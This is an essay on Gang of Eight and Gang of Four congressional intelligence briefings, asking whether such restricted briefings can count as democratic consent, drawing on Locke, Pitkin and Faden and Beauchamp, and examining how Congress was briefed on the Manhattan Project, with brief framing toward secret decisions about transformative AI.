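# Gang of Eight briefings as delegated democratic consent, from covert action to transformative AI

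## Who the eight are, what they must be told and what they may do

The Gang of Eight is the informal name for the eight members of the United States Congress whom a president may brief on the most sensitive covert actions instead of the full intelligence committees. Four are party leaders: the Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The other four are the chairs and senior minority members of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The eight are thus split evenly between majority and minority members of their chambers. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 1980. Presidents have also used similar small briefings for secret programs that covert action law does not cover, and officials have later cited these briefings as proof that Congress agreed.

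In March 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved the supply of Stinger missiles, an American anti-aircraft weapon, to the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The CIA had at first opposed this, partly because the United States could no longer plausibly deny its part in the war once American missiles turned up there. Both intelligence committees had considered the question over the previous year. Two days after Reagan's decision, the CIA's director, William Casey, briefed the committees' four leaders and their staff directors, but not the other members. L. Britt Snider, who recounts this in *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a CIA history of the agency's dealings with Congress, concludes that the leaders apparently agreed with the president. They may have, but the evidence is thin: Casey told them about a decision already made, and neither committee held a follow-up hearing.

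Can silence of that kind, or even a spoken yes, count as consent on behalf of Congress and, through it, the public? And could a few briefed leaders legitimate a secret decision about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy, security and the distribution of power on the scale of the industrial revolution? The answers depend largely on what a president has to tell the eight and what they can lawfully do once they know.

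### Findings and the ordinary duty to inform

The statute 50 U.S.C. 3093 governs presidential approval and reporting of covert actions. Subsection (e) defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the United States' role. The definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional diplomacy, traditional military activity and traditional law enforcement. Secretly arming rebels through a third country is therefore covert action, but secretly intercepting a foreign government's telephone calls to learn its plans is not. Much of the later trouble over restricted briefings arose from this distinction between covert action and intelligence collection.

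Before any agency takes covert action, the president must determine in a written finding that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot retroactively approve what agencies have already done, and it cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute. It must name each agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether third parties will do so. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

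Ordinarily the president then reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. The two committees together had 36 members when Snider wrote. While the action runs, the director of national intelligence and the agencies involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about failures, and must give them the material they request, including the legal basis for the action. But officials carry out these duties with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure.

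### When the president limits notice to the eight

Subsection (c) gives a president three routes, and they are easy to run together.

| | (c)(1): ordinary notice | (c)(2): limited notice | (c)(3): no prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the finding | Both full committees, before the action starts | The eight, plus any other congressional leaders the president adds | Both full committees, afterwards |
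| Reasons the president must give | None | Written reasons for limiting access | A statement of reasons for not giving prior notice |
| What the president owes the full committees later | Continuing information | Access at 180 days, unless the president gives the eight new reasons | Full information "in a timely fashion" |

To use the second route, the president must determine that limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The president alone makes this determination, and the section gives neither the courts nor members of Congress a role in reviewing it. House and Senate negotiators wrote in 1991 that they had in mind operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know, but they did not put this explanation in the statute. Presidents seem to have used limited notice more freely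 than the negotiators intended. Snider reports that they made proportionally greater use of it after the Cold War, as operations against terrorists and drug traffickers put more sources and lives at risk. In *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*, Radsan (2009), a former CIA lawyer, asked whether limited notice could become the rule and full notice the exception.

Paragraph (c)(2) does not itself set a time for telling the eight. The Congressional Research Service, in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), takes the law to require advance notice. That fits the structure of the law, because a president who tells nobody beforehand falls under (c)(3) and must then account to the full committees. On this reading, a president who does not tell the eight before an operation cannot brief only them once it is over. In every case the president must give a signed copy of the finding to the chair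 of each intelligence committee, but the other six members of the eight are not entitled to one.

Within 180 days of submitting the written reasons, the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or submit a new statement that continued limits are essential. The new statement goes to the same eight and starts another 180-day period, with no limit on renewals. The Congressional Research Service has twice overstated how much the full committees must be told. In 2013 it wrote that the renewed reasons go to all committee members. Its *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) applied the "timely fashion" duty of (c)(3) to limited notices under (c)(2). If that were right, briefing only the eight would just briefly delay notice to the full committees. Under the statute as written, a president who renews the reasons every 180 days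 can keep the finding from everyone else on the committees for as long as the operation lasts.

Under subsection (g) the president must still notify those other members that a finding has gone to the eight alone, and must give them a general description of it, consistent with the reasons for "not yet fully informing" them. The words "not yet" suggest that Congress expected full disclosure eventually, but there is no deadline for it. The president decides how much the description conveys. It might name a country and a purpose, or it might be too vague for a member to tell whether there was anything to worry about.

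Subsection (d) also requires the president to notify the eight in writing of any significant change to a covert action they already know about, and of any significant new undertaking under an earlier finding. In judging what is significant, the president must consider the risk to life, the money involved, the likely damage to sources and diplomatic relations if the activity were disclosed, and whether the activity needs wider authority for research, development or operations.

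Finally, the president must keep a record of which members received the finding or notice and when, together with each written statement of reasons. The section does not require minutes, so the record need not show what officials told the members or how the members answered, and the president rather than Congress holds it. Congress added the record, the general description and the 180-day rule only in 2010, so presidents gave many of the best-known restricted briefings without any of them.

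### How the provision arose in 1980

The eight entered the law as a remedy for Congress being told nothing. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required presidents to report CIA covert operations "in a timely fashion" to as many as eight congressional committees, and most people took the phrase to allow a report after the event. On 4 November 1979 Iranian militants overran the American embassy in Tehran. Six Americans avoided capture and hid with Canadian diplomats until a CIA team, posing as a film crew, flew out with them on 28 January 1980. In April a military raid to free the hostages failed at a desert refuelling site when three helicopters developed faults, and a collision during the withdrawal killed American servicemen. The CIA had a large part in both operations, and President Jimmy Carter told no committee about either until it was over.

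Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood why President Carter had not told them. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) quotes one senior Republican as saying, "To hell with the Congress." Birch Bayh, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, was furious and took Carter's silence as distrust of the whole committee. He suggested that in future a president might tell a subcommittee of five or seven members, so that someone responsible for oversight would at least know.

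Bayh's committee was already considering a bill on intelligence oversight. As introduced in February 1980, the bill required prior notice to both intelligence committees. The Carter administration opposed that requirement and preferred to keep the "timely fashion" standard. On 6 May, less than two weeks after the failed raid, the committee adopted language from Senator Daniel Inouye allowing prior notice to be limited to eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances, and the administration supported the amended bill. The Senate approved it 89 to 1 on 3 June (Voteview, *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 680*), and the House voted 385 to 18 on 30 September for the larger bill that carried the provision into law (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 1205*). Congress as a whole therefore agreed that a president could sometimes consult eight of its members in place of the committees. That does not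 by itself mean Congress agreed to whatever the eight might later hear.

The drafters did not require the eight's approval. In May 1976, during debate on the resolution that created the Senate committee, the Republican senator Howard Baker asked for a proviso stating that advance notice meant consultation and gave the committee no right of approval. The 1980 Act kept the proviso. It is now in *General congressional oversight provisions*, 50 U.S.C. 3091(a)(2), and means that the law does not require the committees' approval before an intelligence activity starts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), applied the same principle to the eight, saying that limited notice "calls only for prior consultation, and in no way suggests prior approval".

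Baker wanted to protect the president from a congressional veto, and the clause does that. But if the eight had no power to approve an operation, an administration also cannot easily treat having told them as their approval, as presidents have since found it convenient to do. The committee muddied this point slightly in the same passage by hoping that consultation would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions", since someone who shares the burden of a decision looks much like a party to it.

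Walter Huddleston, the Democrat who managed the bill on the Senate floor, expected the full committees to learn of an operation "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate", under procedures that the committees would write. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found nothing in either committee's rules that appeared to govern these notifications. The 180-day rule now gives the president a decision that Huddleston assigned to the eight, although it does not forbid them from telling their colleagues sooner.

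### Notes, staff and colleagues

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described the usual conditions of a restricted briefing in a letter to President George W. Bush (Harman 2006). Members could not take notes, seek advice from their counsel or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. 50 U.S.C. 3093, which limits whom the president must tell, contains none of these bans. Rollins and Lange argue that no statute restricts whether or how the leaders share the information with other members of their committees, and they found none that governs access by cleared staff.

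The bans come from custom and from the agencies that run the briefings. The Congressional Research Service, relying on Harman's letter, concluded that any procedures existed because the executive had insisted on them. Silvestre Reyes, a Democrat who chaired the House committee during Bush's last two years in office, complained that he couldn't bring a lawyer or subject expert because the administration and the agencies "called the shots". Yet the terms have varied. Casey had the committees' staff directors in the room in 1986. In the late 1970s Bayh sometimes received information that Carter would not give the whole committee. Bayh and the committee's vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, agreed to keep a couple of these matters to themselves and decided to tell the whole committee about a couple of others, and nobody seems to have thought they were breaking the law.

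There is a respectable argument that the law favors sharing. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091(e), officials may not treat the Act as authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. But officials read the "due regard" wording as leaving them some latitude over how widely to brief. A leader who wanted to test the point would also have to consider how the executive might respond, since it controls the supply of information. Banco and Landay (2026) found in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of the director of national intelligence after the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The director's team had accused the lawmakers of leaking.

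The conditions matter most when an operation raises a hard legal question. Radsan quotes Suzanne Spaulding, another former CIA lawyer, who thought it unrealistic to expect eight members "working alone" to sort through complex law, investigate the facts and devise legislation. Party leaders in particular have no reason to be specialists in intelligence law, and the custom keeps out the staff who are.

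### What a member who objects can do

The simplest course for a leader who objects is to tell the president. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2009, rejected colleagues' claims that they were helpless, and said that a complaint to Bush had changed a policy at least once. Snider's history for the CIA gives this view some support. When the committees still object after full discussion, most administrations back down, because they want Congress's support if the operation leaks or ends in disaster. But that evidence concerns whole committees, which have staff to press the questions. A single leader without notes is in a weaker position, and may also be briefed only after a program has begun. When Fox News asked Harman why she had not objected in briefings on Bush's surveillance program, she answered that she "came into an ongoing process" and had believed the legal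 framework was settled.

Funding offers a slower way to apply pressure. Each year Congress appropriates money to the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies, which the agency can use to pay for a covert action without a new appropriation. The director must notify the appropriate committees before making the money available, but does not need their approval. When the CIA later asks Congress to replenish the reserve or to include a continuing operation in the next annual budget, the leaders of the intelligence committees could urge their colleagues to refuse. Agencies may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

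Cutting funds is a real threat to a program that runs for years, but it is useless against an operation that ends within months. The secrecy of the briefing is also an obstacle, since the leaders need the votes of members who have seen, at most, a general description. The Congressional Research Service notes that the leaders would have to inform the committees first or ask them to cut money without saying why.

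Each chamber also has procedures for disclosing classified information. Under the Senate's 1976 resolution, as the Senate Intelligence Committee reprinted it in 1980, any member of the committee may request a vote on making information public, and the committee must meet within five days. If it votes to publish something the executive wants kept secret, it notifies the president and waits five more days. The president can hold up publication by personally objecting in writing and certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The committee may then refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in open session without revealing what the vote is about.

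On paper, this lets Congress override a president's objection. But a dissenting leader needs a majority of the committee to bring the matter to the Senate, and most of the committee does not know the secret. The resolution covers only information in the committee's possession, and it is debatable whether briefing two members puts the information in the committee's possession. As a milder step, the resolution also lets the committee share information with other senators under its own security rules, keeping a written record of who received it.

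A member could also speak on the floor. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone outside Congress from holding members to account for what they say in debate, so the executive could not prosecute. Snider concedes that nobody can do much to stop members who are determined to debate a covert action openly. Their own chamber can still punish them, and in the Senate the penalties for unauthorized disclosure range from censure to removal from the committee and expulsion. The clause therefore lets one member expose a program, at great personal risk and perhaps endangering lives, but gives no means of halting it quietly.

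### The Gang of Four

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, covers only covert action. For other sensitive activities, chiefly programs that collect intelligence, agencies often brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, the Gang of Four. Rollins and Lange found no basis for this practice in statute or in either committee's rules. The practice is older than the committees. Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, officials gave short oral briefings to a chairman, a ranking member and one or two aides, and forbade them to tell anyone else. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee remembered the recipients as "established eunuchs". Since 1980, officials have generally used the four-member briefing only for matters other than covert action.

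Its legality is doubtful. The law requires agencies to keep the full committees informed of these activities too, again with "due regard" for secrecy, and the executive relies mainly on that phrase to defend the practice. The Senate committee accepted in 1980 that officials might, in extremely rare circumstances, withhold certain sensitive aspects of an operation or collection program. Briefing only four people on an entire program for years goes far beyond that. CBS News reported in *Key Dem* that Harman told Bush a president could choose the smaller audience only for covert action. Later intelligence chiefs have defended the practice in narrower terms. Before becoming CIA director in 2009, Leon Panetta told the Senate that it might be prudent where disclosure would put lives at risk, and promised to try to agree with the committees' leaders on when to inform the full committees.

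Members can rely only on an undertaking of that sort. For a Gang of Four briefing, the president need not make a determination about vital interests, give written reasons, conduct a 180-day review or provide a general description to the rest of the committee. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that the executive also gives Gang of Eight briefings on especially sensitive activities other than covert action. The statute makes no provision for these briefings, so none of the safeguards in section 3093 applies, even though the same eight people may attend.

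## When telling a few representatives could count as the public's consent

When an official says that Congress knew about a secret program and went along with it, the official may be describing notice, consultation, acquiescence, consent or ratification. These can look much the same from inside the briefing room, but they permit very different things.

Giving notice means telling people what has been decided. Casey gave notice in March 1986, when he told the intelligence committees' leaders that Reagan had approved the Stinger missiles. In a consultation, the official asks for views before the decision but is free to disregard them. Casey would have consulted the same leaders if he had asked them a week earlier whether the missiles were worth the risk and taken their answers to Reagan. Acquiescence means putting up with something. A senator who dislikes a program, sees no way to stop it and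 lets the matter drop has acquiesced, but may still strongly object. Consent gives a permission that the other party needs. A president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present concur, so a Senate vote for a treaty is consent. Ratification is approval after the event. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without waiting for a law. That August, Congress voted to approve his military orders as if it had authorized them beforehand.

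A useful test is to ask what would have happened if the members had said no. Their objection would have changed nothing if the president was only notifying them, and might have changed the plan if the president was consulting them and found it persuasive. A refusal would have stopped the plan only if the president needed their consent. The eight have no veto, so the law places a restricted briefing somewhere between notice and consultation, and anyone who calls it consent has to show what made it more than that. Even if all eight sincerely agree, anyone making that claim also has to explain why their agreement should count as the agreement of the other 527 members of Congress and of the public that elected them.

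### The case for letting a few decide

Political consent is nearly always indirect. Voters elect members of Congress, the members elect their party leaders, and the party leaders strongly influence who heads the intelligence committees. A voter in Ohio has to obey a statute that Ohio's own members opposed, and few people think this wrongs her. At most, she has accepted a procedure for making decisions. In *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska uses this feature of democratic authority to defend official secrecy. An authoritative decision binds citizens because of who made it and how, whatever its content, and Mokrosinska argues that the right to make such decisions includes a right to keep some of them secret. This is not a right to privacy, because a government, unlike a family or a club, has to answer to the people from whom it withholds information.

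Some decisions also need secrecy and speed, which large assemblies are bad at. In *Federalist 64*, one of the 1787–88 essays defending the proposed Constitution, John Jay observed that treaty negotiations sometimes require both, and that people with useful intelligence will share it more readily if they need not fear discovery. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist 70* that one person can generally act with more decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch than any larger group. Secrecy can even serve informed consent. Chinen (2009) points out in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* that if citizens need accurate information to consent, and publishing it exposes the source, then openness may leave them less informed later. American codebreakers faced this dilemma before Pearl Harbor, when they were reading Japan's diplomatic messages.

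The voter in Ohio may never have had a chance to vote for or against any of the eight. One answer comes from Edmund Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, in which he told the voters who had just elected him that he was now a member of Parliament and no longer a "member of Bristol". He owed them his judgment, he said, and would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. On this view, a party leader can accept on the whole country's behalf something the leader's own constituents would have rejected.

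Some evidence suggests that representatives reason better in private. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) cites studies of the European Council of Ministers and of Swiss parliamentary debates to support the view that closed settings encourage frankness, compromise and better arguments. Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) defends closed deliberation among legislators, but only when combined with outside accountability and a particular way of selecting participants. Both works concern representatives arguing with one another, and the eight leaders do little of that when they listen to officials without notes or staff.

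### Where the case for delegation runs out

Jay and Hamilton give defenders of the Gang of Eight less support than they might hope for. Jay wanted treaty negotiations kept secret, but in the same essay he praised the Constitution for requiring the Senate's concurrence before a treaty took effect. Hamilton wanted a single executive but a numerous legislature, which he thought "best adapted to deliberation and wisdom" and best able to win the people's confidence, and eight people are too few for that. He also warned that when "an artful leader" can easily combine the interests of a small group, its power is more open to abuse than one man's, because people will watch one man more closely. He was writing about a plural executive, and the eight have no executive power. Still, a president who briefs the leaders of both parties gives all eight a reason not to attack the program later, since people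 would ask why they had not attacked it at the time.

The rest of Burke's speech also fits the eight less well. He objected to binding instructions from constituents because they put the decision before the discussion, so that "one set of men deliberate, and another decide". A restricted briefing can have the same fault, because the president makes the decision and the eight only discuss it, if they discuss it at all. Burke also promised his Bristol electors frankness, and they were able to judge him. According to the editor's note to Econlib's edition of the speech, he went against their wishes often enough that he plainly could not win in 1780, so he withdrew and accepted a safe seat from a patron. Voters cannot hold a party leader to account in this way if they don't know what the leader accepted.

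In section 141 of the *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke argued that legislators cannot transfer their lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people granted it to them to make laws and "not to make Legislators". Taken literally, this would forbid much of modern government, since Congress leaves agencies to write detailed rules. His argument seems at first not to apply to the Gang of Eight, who are not legislating when they hear about a covert action that the president already has power to order.

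Locke's rule matters when a program needs something that only a legislature can supply, such as an exception to a criminal statute. Officials who treat the eight's agreement as sufficient are assuming that eight members can change the law for everyone, in private. American constitutional law supports Locke's position. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber acting alone could not overturn the executive's decision to let an immigrant stay in the country, because Congress can alter people's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. If a whole chamber cannot do this alone, neither can eight members. Locke's doctrine of prerogative, the ruler's power to act for the public good without the sanction of law and sometimes against it, does not help a defender of the practice, because a president who relies on prerogative acts on the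 executive's own responsibility and does not need the eight's consent.

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) gives a fuller account of what the eight would owe the public. Thomas Hobbes defined a representative as someone whom others have authorized beforehand to act for them. Other writers defined a representative as someone who must answer to others afterwards. Pitkin thought both definitions too formal because neither explains what a representative should do in between. She argued that representatives should act in the interests of the people they represent and be responsive to them. They need not do as their constituents wish, but they owe a good explanation when they don't. The eight have authorization of a sort, from elections and from the 1980 Act. But they cannot give that explanation while the program stays secret, so their constituents have nothing to respond to.

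### Agreeing to secrets one cannot inspect

Dennis Thompson's "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) considers policies that would fail if they were made public for citizens to judge. It proposes "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". The government admits that it keeps a certain kind of secret and explains why, and citizens debate whether it should, without learning what any particular secret is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) makes the same point with the example of a police raid on the local mafia. Police cannot announce the date of the raid, but this does not make it unjust, and they can announce that they sometimes raid criminals without warning. Immanuel Kant's test of publicity, which the entry discusses, likewise applies to the principle behind an action, so the action itself can remain secret.

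The Gang of Eight meets this standard better than other restricted briefings do, because Congress openly voted for it in 1980 and has never done so for the Gang of Four. But the public rule of 1980 covers who hears about an operation. People can accept that some covert actions are too sensitive for the full committees without agreeing to the overthrow of any particular government. As Mokrosinska notes, Thompson himself conceded that officials may reveal too little for a valid authorization.

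Mokrosinska objects more radically that necessity can never authorize secrecy. She takes her argument from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. Suppose a legislature lists the emergencies in which officials may suspend the normal rules. An emergency then arises that is not on the list, and officials argue that it is grave enough to suspend the list. Tushnet concludes that an emergency power of this kind only looks limited. In a later essay, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska allows that a community may come to have no reason, all things considered, to regret a secret measure. Borrowing a term from the philosopher David Owen, she calls such a measure vindicated, but this later vindication does not mean that anyone had authority to act at the time.

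This seems too strong as a claim about every rule with an exception. Legislatures let ambulances run red lights without undermining traffic law. The argument is much stronger when the official who wants the exception also decides whether it applies, as under the 1980 Act, where the president alone determines that circumstances are extraordinary. Later vindication does not support the claim that the eight consented, either. If the public ends up glad that an operation happened, it has formed its own opinion, and what eight people said in private years before adds little to it.

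### Six conditions

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent in medicine. In the first, a patient has consented once the hospital has followed its rules, which usually means getting a signed form. In the second, she has consented only if she autonomously authorized the treatment, meaning that she substantially understood it, nobody else substantially controlled her choice, and she intentionally gave permission. A hospital can easily have a signed form without this authorization. Authorizing something is also more than going along with it, because the person who authorizes it takes on some responsibility for what follows.

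The record that a president must keep of who received a finding, and when, is a good deal like the form. To show that there was authorization as well, and that it reached beyond the eight to the public, one would need to establish six things:

1. Mandate: the public, or Congress acting openly for it, has given these members authority to agree to this kind of decision.
2. Information: the members learn the main facts, the legal basis, the risks and the alternatives, accurately and before the decision.
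3. Access to advice: they can consult people who understand the subject and do not answer to the officials seeking agreement.
4. Power to refuse: a no from them stops, delays or changes the program, or sends it to a body that can do so.
5. A reliable record: an account exists of what officials told the members and how they answered, and the officials do not control it alone.
6. Later review: the full committees, Congress, the courts and eventually the public can examine the decision and hold to account both those who made it and those who agreed to it.

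The mandate requirement comes from Locke and from the authorization half of Pitkin's account. The information requirement comes from Faden and Beauchamp's condition of understanding. Chinen applies the same condition to politics, where an agreement involves no real assent if one side has improperly withheld relevant facts. Access to advice follows from it, because a layperson may not understand a technical or legal description until an expert explains what it leaves out. Advice also restores a little of the discussion that Burke took for granted. The power to refuse applies the requirement of freedom from control to agreements with the government. Review provides the accountability in Pitkin's account, and without a record there would be little to review. People often consent without records in private life, but here officials are claiming the consent of millions who were not present, and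 those people need some way to check.

### A proxy in a closed room

Suppose a woman has signed a document naming her brother as her health-care proxy, the person who decides on her treatment when she cannot. She is unconscious after an accident. Ninety minutes before an operation, the surgeon takes the brother aside and describes it for ten minutes. He may not take notes or talk to the family doctor, another surgeon or his parents, and the team will operate whatever he says. He says, "I understand." The surgeon writes the time of the conversation in the file, and the hospital later tells the family that he agreed.

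The brother has a clear mandate, which the eight cannot show. He also has some information, all of it from the surgeon. He has no advice and no power to refuse, and the only record is a time in the hospital's own file. Few people would say that the woman had consented through him. If he could call the family doctor, he would understand the operation better, but he still wouldn't have consented to it, because his answer would change nothing. If instead he could not call anyone, but the surgeon had to stop if he objected, his yes would be consent, though of a poor kind. He would have made a decision and would bear some responsibility for it, but his family could fairly complain that the surgeon had steered him.

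The comparison with medical consent is imperfect. A surgeon ordinarily needs permission to operate, while a president can often act lawfully without asking anyone in Congress and must then defend the action on the executive's own authority. The eight also speak for a public whose members disagree, whereas a proxy speaks for one person, whose wishes the proxy may know well.

In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient when there is no time to find a proxy, and lawyers sometimes call this implied consent. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds a similar idea in Thompson's remark that citizens might well consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity". Implied consent can be a good reason to treat the patient, but it depends on a guess about what she would have said, and the doctors could make the same guess without speaking to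 a relative. Likewise, a president who argues that the public would have agreed gains little from having briefed the eight, beyond some evidence of how eight experienced politicians reacted.

### Whether silence is consent

Members often leave a restricted briefing without saying yes or no, and officials have pointed to their silence as agreement. Silence sometimes is agreement, as in an example from A. John Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. By saying nothing, the members tacitly consent to the change.

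Simmons explains why silence is enough in such a case. The board members know that the chairman is asking for their consent. They have a reasonable time to object and can tell when it is over. Objecting is easy and does them no serious harm. The example also depends on an objection being able to change the outcome, though Simmons does not list this as a separate requirement. If the meeting will be on Tuesday regardless, the chairman is making an announcement, and the members have nothing to consent to.

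Restricted briefings usually fail these tests. Since the law does not require the members' approval, they have good reason to think that nobody is asking for it. The law also gives them no set period in which to object. They can easily complain in private, but the president decides what effect that has, and objecting in a speech on the Senate floor could end the speaker's career or get somebody killed.

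Silence is still some evidence of what the eight thought. If eight politicians from both parties heard a full and accurate account of a program and none complained, it probably did not strike them as outrageous. The inference is weaker if the account was partial or the program was already running. An administration that wanted silence to count for more could tell the eight that an operation will begin on the first of next month unless three of them object by the twentieth of this month, and then keep its word.

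Locke gives a reason to be wary of consent built up by habit. In section 94 he supposes that early peoples, by "a tacit Consent", left their disputes to one good man, with no safeguard except their confidence in his uprightness. His authority then passed by custom to worse successors, and the people could not feel safe until they had placed the legislature in "collective Bodies of Men". Members of Congress have likewise put up with a customary ban on notes and advisers at restricted briefings, but that doesn't bind later members.

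### What can be met in part

A defender of restricted briefings can fairly reply that hardly any real consent fully meets all six conditions. Patients seldom understand surgery well, and members of Congress vote on long bills they have not read. Faden and Beauchamp allow for this by treating understanding and freedom from control as matters of degree and asking for a substantial amount of each. If the eight heard most of the facts, brought one cleared lawyer and left a sealed note with the committee, the briefing would do fairly well on information, advice and record. Review can also be partial, since a public inquiry after 20 years is worse than one after two but much better than none.

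The power to refuse also varies in strength, since an objection might end a program, delay it for a month or send it to the full committees. But the eight must be able to give some answer that would change what happens. If they can't, giving them more information doesn't give them a say in the decision. A mandate can be broad or narrow, but a given decision falls either inside it or outside it, and the eight cannot extend it by agreeing to something nobody asked them to decide. Doing well on the other conditions cannot make up for a missing mandate or a complete lack of power to refuse.

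A president could give the eight the power to refuse without any change in the law, by promising to drop an operation if, say, five of them objected. The mandate has to come from Congress, which so far has authorized them only to hear and advise. After *Chadha*, Congress probably could not give them a legally binding veto, but it could openly ask them to give or withhold agreement on its behalf, and back them with its votes on funding. It could also ratify a decision later, as it did for Lincoln in 1861, though only to the extent that its members know what they are approving.

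## The atomic bomb: a few leaders in 1944, a joint committee from 1946

By 1944 the atomic bomb was costing more than the War Department could quietly take from its existing budget. Officials told seven leaders of Congress what they were building and asked them to help hide the spending. Two years later, after the bomb had become public knowledge, Congress passed a public law creating an 18-member committee with a legal right to know what the government was doing with atomic energy. The wartime effort, known as the Manhattan Project, is the nearest precedent for building a transformative technology in secret, and some people now call for a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work).

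### Why the War Department told anyone

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers. Groves told people only what their jobs required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account, this rule covered members of Congress, and nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position." The Army could apply the rule to Congress while it funded the project with money already appropriated for military engineering. By early 1944, officials expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and they had to start planning who would run atomic energy after the war. They consulted President Franklin Roosevelt, who told them to brief the leaders of both parties in each chamber.

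Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated how Congress came to fund the bomb, emphasizes a different motive in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She says officials feared that Germany was moving faster and decided that diverted funds were no longer enough. Both accounts may be right, but officials had feared a German bomb from the start without telling Congress, so the amount of money they needed next better explains why they went to Congress in 1944.

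On 18 February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson went to House Speaker Sam Rayburn's office with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research. The House majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, joined them. Stimson went over the project's history, what it had cost so far and what it would cost to finish. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall discussed the part it might play in Allied strategy. The three congressmen pledged their full support and promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

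In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators. Two were the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White. The others, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, were the chairman and senior minority member of the military appropriations subcommittee. Marshall was out of town, so the War Department's budget officer took his place. The senators promised to help, say nothing and prevent public discussion.

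The official account thus names seven members, although Statecraft's introduction puts the number at eight. The group looks much like the later Gang of Eight, except that its committee members were appropriators, as one would expect, since the officials had come to ask for money.

### $800 million for "expediting production"

According to Statecraft, Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944 through a military spending bill that described the money as being for "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about it. One senator objected to a provision that he thought had little to do with military spending, and committee members discussed matters such as cadet training. Stimson and his colleagues had asked the leaders to discourage questions, but Edmondson could not establish whether the leaders had needed to. Members may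 not have noticed a phrase as dull as "expediting production".

Some appropriators knew there was a secret project but not what it was. Robert Patterson, Stimson's under secretary, described their position to him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Patterson and Marshall had spoken about the project in general terms, off the record, to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. In February 1945 Patterson also asked the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which handled requests for extra money, to let the department move other funds into "expediting production". He told its members that the project was most secret, that the president had ordered it and that it was very important to winning the war. He answered one question, saying the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and then declined to answer several others. He reported to Stimson that the subcommittee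 had shown no opposition.

The members acquiesced at most, because they could not have compared the project with any other use of $1.2 billion. They knew only the price and the War Department's assurance that the project was worth it. When President Harry Truman announced the bomb in August 1945, he put the total cost at $2 billion.

### The members who asked questions

Truman had earlier come close to finding out. As a senator he chaired a committee that looked for waste in the war effort, and in 1943 its staff became curious about a large plant at Pasco, Washington, where the Army was preparing to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned him on 17 June. In the part of the transcript reposted as *Truman* (2005), Stimson said that he was one of only two or three men in the world who knew about the matter and that it belonged to an important secret development. "Well, all right then," Truman replied.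 His committee nevertheless decided at some point to visit Pasco, and Patterson recalled that the department refused.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He inspected military sites himself and had noticed that the Army would not let him into the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Patterson had talked him out of a visit about a year earlier. On 24 February 1945, Engel and two friendlier committee members, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, met Patterson and Groves. Engel said he had a duty to learn what the War Department was buying with public money and would demand an investigation unless he found out more.

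Patterson answered that Stimson had already discussed the project with the Speaker and the leaders. Barely a year after the first briefing, an official was using it as a reason for a member of Congress to stop asking. Patterson also told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He urged them to rely on the standing of those who did, including Bush and the companies doing the work.

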